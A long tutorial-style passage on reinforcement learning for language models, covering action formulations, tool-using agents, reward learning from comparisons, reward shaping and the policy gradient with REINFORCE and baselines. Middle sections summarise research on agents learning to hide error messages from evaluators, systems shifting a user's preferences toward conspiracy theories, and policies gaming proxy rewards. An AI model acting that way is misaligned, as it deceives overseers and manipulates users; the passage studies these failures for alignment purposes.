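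People judge whole responses because they can't tell whether "not" is a good fifth word without reading the rest of the sentence. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) conclude that the whole response is the natural action in RLHF, since only complete responses receive a true reward, and that modelling partial responses is an unnecessary complication.

The response-level formulation changes how the algorithm assigns credit, but the policy still generates the response token by token. Pretraining has already concentrated the probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which makes a choice among 10^112 actions feasible. The formulation also saves memory because REINFORCE needs no critic, whereas PPO may need four models loaded at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic).

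Ahmadian and colleagues tested this with Llama and Pythia models on a summarisation task and a dialogue task. REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate, depending on the model and the data. They also varied how much PPO relies on the critic's estimates for partial responses instead of the rewards that follow. The more PPO relied on the critic, the lower the reward it reached.

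These results conflict less with RTO's than they seem to, because both groups found that PPO does poorly when the only score comes at the end. One group responded by treating the whole response as a single action, while Zhong and colleagues added rewards within the response. They did not compare RTO with REINFORCE, so their benchmarks cannot settle which approach is better. Without a reliable signal for partial responses, the simpler single-action formulation loses nothing. The token-level formulation is worth the extra complexity when a second model, a good critic or restarts can provide that signal.

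### When a user or a tool replies

Neither view of a single reply covers a conversation. Suppose a tool returns a or b with equal probability between the first and second tokens of the two-token model, whatever the first token was. The reward is 1 if the second token is the matching capital letter and 0 otherwise. A policy that chooses the second token based on the tool's output can earn 1 every time, while a response fixed in advance has an expected return of at most 0.5. Zhong and colleagues use essentially this example to prove that such a gap can exist, and they mention a language model with an external search engine as a practical case.

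The turn-level formulation handles this by ending the action where the model stops writing and waits for a reply. With only one turn, it is the same as the response-level formulation. With several turns, an early action can lead to higher reward later. This matters for the user in the previous section who wanted either a short or a detailed answer. In response-level training, a clarifying question ends the episode, so the reward model has to score it as though it were an answer. Turn-level training allows the question to be rewarded for the better answer that follows, provided that a real or simulated user replies.

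*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains agents for software engineering, defines the state as the prompt with all tool calls and outputs so far. It calls transitions deterministic because they only join pieces of text. But the next state includes the tool's output, so the transition is deterministic only if the state and action determine that output. They do for a calculator, but not for a live search engine or a person. Ren and colleagues accordingly treat each observation as a random draw that depends on the history and the latest action.

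Restarting also becomes harder. If an agent has deleted a file, restoring the transcript to an earlier point does not bring the file back, so a fair restart has to restore the file system too. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) makes this hidden part of the state explicit by modelling each environment as a POMDP. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses POMDPs for agents in general.

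Even without restarts, every tool call pauses the episode until the tool returns a result, and search services may charge for each query. Shen and colleagues describe ways to avoid these problems, including ZeroSearch, in which a language model simulates the search engine and produces both useful and irrelevant documents. The policy then learns from the simulator's transitions and may do worse wherever a real search engine behaves differently.

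### Which tokens count as actions

An agent's transcript is one sequence of tokens, but the model writes only some of them. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens to request a web page, and the tool returns a page of 500 tokens. Those 500 tokens belong to the state because the model reads them before writing its next message, but they are not actions because the policy did not choose them.

Software can easily get this wrong. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, including the tool's, so a program that treats the transcript as one response would also raise the probability of the page whenever the episode went well. About 90% of the tokens in that update would train the model to predict web pages. The standard remedy is to mask the environment's tokens out of the loss while leaving them in the input. Shen and colleagues credit Search-R1, a 2025 method for training search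 agents, with making this rule explicit, and add that the same tokens must stay out of the importance ratios and the reference penalty. In *A²TGPO* (2026), too, only the model's own tokens contribute to the policy gradient.

Papers differ on whether the action includes the model's reasoning. In *SAPO*'s (2026) setup of the ALFWorld household tasks, each message contains reasoning followed by a command, and the program passes only the command to the environment. *SAPO* treats the whole message as the action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) counts only the command as the action, and objects that the usual loss weights reasoning and command tokens equally, although the environment responds only to the command.

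What counts as an action affects what an algorithm can compute. The probability of a whole message is the product of its token probabilities, but the probability of a command alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many of these to add up. In practice, the reasoning therefore stays in the loss, and how much weight it should have is an open question. The weight can hardly be zero, since the reasoning changes which command comes next.

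### Turns, tokens or both

The simplest way to train an agent is to keep the token-level formulation and add the mask. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the process uneven, because each step within a message adds one token to the state, but the end of a message adds a whole web page. They expect a critic to struggle with this mixture. Their alternative, turn-PPO, treats each message as one action, and its critic estimates the expected return once per turn, just before the model writes.

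The comparison of GRPO, token-level PPO and Turn-PPO used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. GRPO training collapsed in three of five set-ups, while both forms of PPO completed all five. Turn-PPO had the highest average reward in every set-up, but its lead varied widely. It scored 0.75 against 0.73 for token-level PPO on WebShop with a three-billion-parameter model, and 3.74 against 2.90 on Sokoban with a seven-billion-parameter model. Turn-PPO also limits policy changes for a whole message at once instead of token by token, so the results don't show that the uneven transitions caused token-level PPO's lower rewards.

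Ren and colleagues measured how much the critic's estimates varied within each of 2,048 episodes of a search agent, which had about eight turns each. In the median episode, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation. This fits the turn-level view, since a tool's reply can add information that the model's own writing cannot. However, a further experiment suggests that the tokens within a turn should not get equal credit. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a four-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt on three benchmarks after different kinds of training.

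| Credit assigned to | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (standard PPO) | 40.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| Turns only | 41.8 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| Turns, then tokens within each turn | 48.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |

Changing the unit from tokens to turns improved results slightly, and using both improved them much more. In the combined method, each turn's credit sets the average credit for its tokens, and the critic's estimates within the turn determine which tokens get more or less than that average. Each row shows the best checkpoint from a single training run, so the small differences between the first two rows could be noise. The larger differences are less likely to be noise because they are in the same direction on all three benchmarks.

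Other work changes the rewards instead. An outcome score at the end of a ten-turn search gives little information about which searches were useful. *A²TGPO* builds on an earlier method that rewards each turn before the last according to how much it changed the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer. A search that finds the right document can then earn credit even if the model later misreads it. This requires a known correct answer, which a request for advice usually doesn't have.

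## Rewards learned from human comparisons

In RLHF, people usually say only which of two responses they prefer, and the reward model has to turn these choices into numbers.

### From choices to scores

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

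The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. In the two-token example, where BB earns 2, AA earns 1 and AB earns 0, people would choose BB over AA 73% of the time and over AB 88% of the time.

In practice the choices are known and the scores are not. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the following loss, averaged over all comparisons, where y_w is the response the person preferred and y_l the other one:

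loss = −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer BB to AA. If the reward model scores the two equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores BB higher by 1, the loss falls to 0.58, close to its minimum. If it scores BB higher by 3, the loss rises to 0.86, because such a large gap adds a large loss for each of the 27 people who chose AA.

The disagreement sets the size of the gap. If all 100 people chose BB, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and we could learn only the order from the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the order alone is not always enough to find the best policy. For example, suppose a cautious action always earns 1, while a risky one earns either 0 or some larger amount with equal probability. The cautious action is better if the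 larger amount is 1.5 and worse if it is 3, though the order of the outcomes is the same in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues also warn that recovering the reward gaps depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement as chance. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% a detailed one, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every user chose the short answer 60% of the time, so it does not show whether users disagree with each other or each have only a weak preference.

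### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose we add some amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. The amount cancels in every comparison:

[R(x, y) + c(x)] − [R(x, y′) + c(x)] = R(x, y) − R(x, y′)

No number of comparisons can therefore determine c(x), though comparisons can in principle determine everything else about the return. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that σ is invertible, so exact choice probabilities determine the difference in return between any two trajectories. This assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and see everything that matters.

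The missing amount does not affect which policy is best. The policy doesn't choose the prompts, so adding c(x) changes every policy's expected return equally, by the average of c(x) over the prompts. If we add 10 to every reward in the two-token example, the starting policy's expected return goes from 0.9 to 10.9 and that of a policy that always writes BB goes from 2 to 12, so the difference between them is still 1.1.

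A response that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 1 on another, because two terrible answers can produce the same comparison data as two excellent ones. To compare reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

The amount added to the reward must be the same for every response to the prompt. A bonus of 0.01 per token doesn't meet this condition, because it adds 3 to the reward for a 300-token answer and 0.5 to the reward for a 50-token answer.

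### Spreading the reward over tokens

Reward models learn from comparisons of complete responses, so the token-level formulation usually puts the whole score on the last token. The reward model may give unpredictable scores to responses that the length limit cuts off mid-sentence. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that reach the end marker and penalising the others.

A single reward at the end of 300 tokens gives little indication of which tokens were good. One can add rewards along the way, but careless additions change what the policy learns. Klassen (2016) illustrates this with a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at its goal. Suppose a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal is added to speed up learning. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the bicycle can earn more by riding in circles forever than by reaching the goal.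 Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle did something similar in 1998, riding in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

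They proved that the optimal policies stay the same whatever the transition probabilities. When γ = 1, Φ must be zero once the episode has ended. Conversely, they proved that an addition without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some decision process. With a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, the bicycle would lose 3 for each step back, so circling would no longer increase its total reward.

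For text with γ = 1, the terms added to the reward along a response are Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1), then Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2), and so on to 0 − Φ(s_T). These sum to −Φ(s_1), which depends only on the prompt because s_1 is the prompt.

In the two-token example, let Φ after the first token be the best return still available, which is 1 after A and 2 after B. Let Φ be zero for the prompt and for complete responses.

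| Response | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| AB | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| BA | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| BB | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

The returns are unchanged, but B now gets a higher reward than A immediately, and a bad second token gets a penalty equal to the return it loses. Anyone who knew this potential would already know the best response. A rough guess is less helpful but just as safe. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as using that potential for the learner's initial estimates of the returns. A bad guess then slows learning but does not change the goal.

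Chan and colleagues take their token rewards from the reward model. A transformer computes its score from a weighted combination of the tokens, and these attention weights roughly indicate which tokens mattered. Their method, Attention Based Credit, divides the score among the tokens in proportion to the weights. If BB scores 2 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the two tokens get 1.4 and 0.6. The reward model already computes the weights when it scores a response, so the method adds almost no computation. The table gives the average reward during training.

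| Task | Score on last token | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly across the tokens achieved most of the gain, so receiving rewards earlier seems to have mattered more than the information in the attention weights. A language model judging the dialogue responses preferred those from the model trained with attention-weighted rewards 69% of the time. On film reviews, only attention weighting helped. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, training with the score on the last token often collapsed, while all the versions with token rewards stayed stable.

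Chan and colleagues argue that their method is potential-based shaping, so it cannot change the best policy. This is not quite right when responses are sampled, because the attention weights and the score come from the finished response. The reward for the first token therefore depends on later tokens, whereas a potential may depend only on the text so far. The rewards still add up to the original score, so every policy has the same expected return as before. But PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, so it can learn to prefer a worse response. Suppose AB scored 0.5 instead of 0, and the second token received 10% of the attention in AA and 80% in AB. The second token would earn 0.1 in AA and 0.4 in AB, so PPO would learn to write AB. Leaving half of the score on the last token, which the method allows, would fix this case, because the second token would then earn 0.55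 in AA and 0.45 in AB.

Another weakness is that attention weights are never negative, so even the good tokens in a low-scoring response are penalised. *TLCR* (2024) addresses this by having GPT-4 improve rejected responses with as few edits as possible. A second model learns from the edits to predict whether a token is good or bad, and gives each token a reward between −1 and 1. These rewards replace the score for the whole response instead of dividing it up, so the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. A response can get a higher total reward just by containing more tokens that the model rates as good.

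### Why γ is 1, and when it might not be

A discount factor below 1 would make the discounted reward depend on the answer's length. With γ = 0.99 per token, a score given at the last token would keep 61% of its value for a 50-token answer but only 5% for a 300-token answer. The 50-token answer would beat the 300-token one even if it scored 1 and the longer answer scored 2. People who preferred the longer answer had already taken its length into account, so discounting would reverse their preference.

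Responses always end, but an agent that keeps a server online may run indefinitely. If it receives a reward of 1 for each day without a failure, then over an infinite run, an agent that fails every other day has the same infinite undiscounted return as one that never fails. With γ = 0.99 per day, the return is at most 100, and the agent that never fails has the higher return.

Lambert expects discounting to matter again for agents that use tools and browse the web, since their actions are separate decisions with different long-term consequences. The discount should then probably apply per turn or per hour rather than per token. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a task completed on the tenth turn earns 63% of its full reward, however many words the agent wrote. If the only aim is to limit tool use, subtracting a small amount from the reward for each call is easier to interpret. Any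 shaping rewards have to use the same γ, because a discounted reward is worth more when it is moved to an earlier step.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people judge what actually happened. But the evaluator, like the policy in the section on states, may not see all the relevant facts. When a model answers a question using a web search, the person rating the answer usually hasn't read the pages the model read.

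Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the trajectory with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard reward modelling then learns how good a trajectory looks to the evaluator, and training maximises this instead of the true return.

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 2, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2, because the user doesn't know to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The installation succeeds half the time. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log contains neither a success nor an error message, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation. The evaluator therefore values such a log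 at 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2.

| What the agent does | True expected return | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.2 |

Training on these judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. The honest policy would look best only if the evaluator suspected a hidden failure more than half the time. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of suspicion at which the learned behaviour should switch in their own version of the example, and their experiments matched it.

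In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, a policy looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, if successful installations are normally silent and the evaluator is suspicious, the agent learns to print long, unwanted logs. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these problems relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal. The result also covers DPO, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid these problems.

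One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the model that fits the rewards. In four test settings, this produced the truly optimal policy three times, while the standard method never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The method needs to know what evaluators believe, although small errors in this do little harm when the comparisons otherwise determine the return. Sometimes the comparisons don't determine it. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so comparisons cannot separate the value of the two cases. The only real solution then is to give evaluators more information, for instance by paying some of them to inspect complete records or letting them question the system about what it did.

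### When the system can change what people want

The reward in an MDP is a fixed function, but Lambert and colleagues point out that human preferences drift all the time. A system that talks to someone every day may cause some of that drift. Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend the MDP to cover this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. Each state of mind has its own reward function.

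In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob values the first conspiracy theory at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories give a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises this total will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks are close to this case.

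Always using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out unconvinced. If he already believes the theories, the system will keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The same problem arises with a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought.

Adding the person's state of mind to the state makes the process Markov again, but the mathematics still does not determine whether the person's earlier or later self should judge the result. The same numbers could describe unwelcome influence or a pupil who hates piano lessons and later treasures them, where the influence seems welcome.

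The problem is milder in ordinary RLHF on single replies. The policy's reply cannot change the preferences of the annotators whose comparisons trained the reward model, and there is no later step at which a changed user gives a higher score. The problem gets worse when developers train on long conversations with feedback from the users themselves. Shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count, removes the incentive in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can create incentives for other kinds of influence. They also compared eight objectives designed for changing preferences. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings it allowed the system to do nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

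### When the score stops tracking quality

Limited training data can also cause a reward model to fail, even when people see everything and their preferences don't change. The model's errors matter more as training goes on, because training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If only the rare response has this feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Optimisation multiplies each response's probability by e^(R/λ), where R is its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

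| Optimisation | Probability of the rare response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward is reasonably accurate for the two common responses, so quality rises at first. Quality then falls as the policy shifts to the rare response, while the average reward keeps rising.

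Gao and colleagues measured this effect systematically in 2022. Asking people to judge thousands of responses at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took their place. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from these labels. The team then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used PPO as well as best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy has moved, the gold scores followed these curves:

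best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a score of 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. Policies with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than policies with 1.2 billion, but peaked at nearly the same distance.

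DPO-style training has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits its win rates. A decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks every response correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour responses that optimisation can find.

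Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The peak gold score should grow roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

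More data helps little, because 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only about 40%. The result also implies that K should grow in step with log M, which gives a rule for when to stop. The theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', whereas a real reward model learns about whole classes of responses at once. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and tests with human judges to future work.

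A limit on KL divergence may not prevent a policy from over-optimising a proxy reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO against such a reward. The model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01. Because the proxy reward was rising, only a check on true accuracy would have caught the decline.

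Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model, which lets people mark down responses that exploit the old model's errors. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Another option is to train several reward models and use a pessimistic combination of their scores, such as the lowest. A response that exploits an error in one model then gains little unless the others also overrate it. This works less well when the models share an error, for instance because they were all trained on comparisons in which annotators tended to pick the longer answer.

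## The probability of a trajectory and the policy gradient

Once every response has a reward, the next step is to find how to change θ to increase the expected return J(θ). Starting from the probability of a trajectory, we can rewrite the gradient of J(θ) in a form that can be estimated from samples.

### The probability of a trajectory

The starting distribution ρ_0 supplies a first state, the policy picks an action, the transition probabilities supply the next state, and so on to the end. The probability of the whole run is the product of these factors:

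p_θ(τ) = ρ_0(s_0) × π_θ(a_0|s_0) × P(s_1|s_0, a_0) × π_θ(a_1|s_1) × P(s_2|s_1, a_1) × ...

With θ = 0.5, suppose the can-collecting robot starts with a high battery (probability 1), searches (1), drops to a low battery (0.3), searches again (0.5) and does not run out of charge (0.8). The probability of this trajectory is the product of these factors, 0.12. Only the 0.5 depends on θ.

The two-token example has one prompt, and the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next text, so ρ_0 and every P equal 1. The probability of each trajectory is therefore the product of the policy's probabilities for its two tokens. As calculated earlier, this is 0.3 each for AA, AB and BB and 0.1 for BA, and J is still 0.9.

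### Deriving the gradient

The expected return is a sum over all possible trajectories:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

Let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to every parameter at once. The return of a given trajectory does not contain θ, so only the probability changes:

∇J(θ) = Σ R(τ) ∇p_θ(τ)

This is correct but impractical to compute. There are too many trajectories to sum over, and we can't yet estimate the sum by sampling because, as Lambert points out in his lectures, ∇p_θ(τ) is not a probability distribution.

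In the example, let z be the *logit* of A at the first token, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, so that π(A|x) = σ(z) with the same function σ as in the Bradley-Terry model. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The probabilities of AA, AB, BA and BB therefore change with z at rates of 0.12, 0.12, −0.06 and −0.18. These rates cannot be used as probabilities for sampling responses, because two of them are negative.

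The way out is the *log-derivative identity*. The derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u, so

∇log p_θ(τ) = ∇p_θ(τ) / p_θ(τ), and hence ∇p_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)

Substituting this puts the probability back in front as a weight, which makes the sum an average over trajectories from the policy:

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)]

A program never has to compute that weight, since likely trajectories simply turn up more often in the sample.

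The logarithm also turns the long product into a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log ρ_0(s_0) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

The starting term and the transition terms do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero. What remains is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)]

The robot is a good check because its transitions are random. On a low battery, it searches with probability θ and recharges otherwise. At θ = 0.5, the derivative of log θ is 2 and that of log(1 − θ) is −2. A successful second search (12% of shifts, return 4) gives 4 × 2 = 8, running flat (3%, return −1) gives −2, and recharging (15%, return 2) gives −4. The other 70% of shifts never reach a low battery and give 0. The average is 0.96 − 0.06 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is the slope of J(θ) = 3.4 + 0.3θ. A learner could estimate this slope by counting shifts, without knowing how likely a search is to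 drain the battery, so the world can stay what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls "an unknown, non-differentiable source of samples".

### REINFORCE and the policy gradient theorem

The simplest algorithm samples some trajectories, averages R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) over them, and moves θ a little in that direction. Williams (1992) presented it in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and named it REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the eligibility is ∇log π. Williams proved that the average update lies exactly along the gradient when all parameters share one learning rate. If the rates differ but are all positive, the average update still raises J to first order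 wherever the gradient isn't zero.

Williams worked with small networks whose units output 0 or 1 at random. For a unit that outputs 1 with probability p = σ(z), the derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is the output minus p. The same rule applies to the first token here if we treat A as 1 and B as 0. The derivative is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 after an A and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 after a B. The second token's probabilities do not depend on z, so they add nothing to the derivative.

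| Response | Probability | Reward | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate with 0.9 subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| AB | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.36 |
| BA | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| BB | 0.3 | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.66 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Variance | | | | 0.422 | 0.142 |

The probability-weighted average of the four estimates is −0.24, which matches a direct calculation. The expected return is 0.5 after an initial A and 1.5 after an initial B, so J = 1.5 − π(A|x), and its slope with respect to z is −1 × 0.24 = −0.24. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the logit of A after A, and −0.15 for the logit of A after B. A gradient step with step size 1 on all three logits raises J from 0.9 to about 1.00.

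Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, wrote the same gradient in 1999 as a sum over states, a result now known as the *policy gradient theorem*:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π_θ(a|s)

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. For z, only the prompt contributes to the sum, which is 0.5 × 0.24 − 1.5 × 0.24 = −0.24. The formula has no derivative of d(s), even though changing z also changes how often the policy reaches the states xA and xB, because Q(x, A) and Q(x, B) already include the effect of everything that follows the first token.

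REINFORCE uses one sampled return in place of Q. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Williams with the theorem for episodes that end and Sutton's group with the general discounted case, though Sutton and colleagues say Williams's theory can be read as implying theirs. Their main addition was a proof that a learned estimate of Q can replace the sampled return and still give the exact gradient, if the estimate meets certain conditions. They thought an estimate of this kind was essential for fast learning, and said that REINFORCE was slow and had received little attention. Williams had also found it slow, especially over long episodes, where it spreads credit evenly over all past steps. REINFORCE has since become a serious competitor to PPO for language models, which start from a policy that already produces good text.

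Lambert shows that the derivation reduces to a few lines of code. The program adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, multiplies the sum by the return (usually minus a baseline), averages over the batch, and flips the sign. Standard software then computes the derivative. Programmers call the result a loss, but a low value does not indicate a good policy. Without a baseline, a policy that always writes AB and one that always writes BB both have a loss of zero, although the first has a return of zero and the second a return of 2.

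### Subtracting a baseline

A single estimate can point the wrong way. Each AA in the sample pushes the logit of A up by 0.4, although A is the worse first token, and only the larger push from BB corrects this on average. Williams noted that with only two actions to choose from, an algorithm of this kind always has some chance of settling on the worse one.

Subtracting a baseline b from the return helps. The estimate becomes (R(τ) − b) ∇log π_θ(a|s), and the part with b averages to zero over the actions available in any state:

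E[b ∇log π_θ(a|s)] = b Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s) = b Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) = b ∇(Σ_a π_θ(a|s)) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of one action lowers the total probability of the others. This is why the derivatives in the table average 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The baseline can be a constant, or it can depend on the prompt or the tokens so far, but not on the action itself.

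Setting the baseline b to the average reward, 0.9, leaves the mean estimate at −0.24 but reduces the variance from 0.422 to 0.142. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient's magnitude would take about 730 sampled responses without the baseline and about 250 with it.

A baseline is nearly indispensable when rewards are learned. Human comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant. If the reward model scored all four responses 10 points higher, the variance without a baseline would be about 30, but subtracting the average reward would cancel the extra 10 points.

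Williams's analysis offered no basis for choosing between baselines. The expected return from the state is a good rule of thumb, but it does not exactly minimise the variance, although *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states that it does. In the example, the variance with baseline b is 0.132 + 0.24 × (b − 1.1)², so the best baseline is 1.1, above the expected return of 0.9. It is higher because draws that begin with B have the larger derivative, which gives their rewards more weight. The difference in variance is small here (0.132 against 0.142), but a baseline above 2.2 would give a higher variance than using no baseline.

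In practice, the baseline is often the average reward of K responses to the same prompt. If that average includes the response under evaluation, the baseline depends on the action, and the mean gradient shrinks to (K − 1)/K of its value. With four responses it would be −0.18 instead of −0.24. The direction is unchanged, so a higher learning rate makes up for the shrinkage. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids it by averaging only the other K − 1 rewards.

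### Dropping rewards that came earlier

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up after the first of two messages. The second message can't have caused it, yet the formula so far multiplies each message's derivative by the total return.

Let C_t be the sum of the rewards received before step t. By the time the policy picks a_t, C_t is already fixed, so it acts as a baseline. The proof above applies, and C_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) averages to zero. Dropping it leaves

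∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t G_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)], where G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + ...

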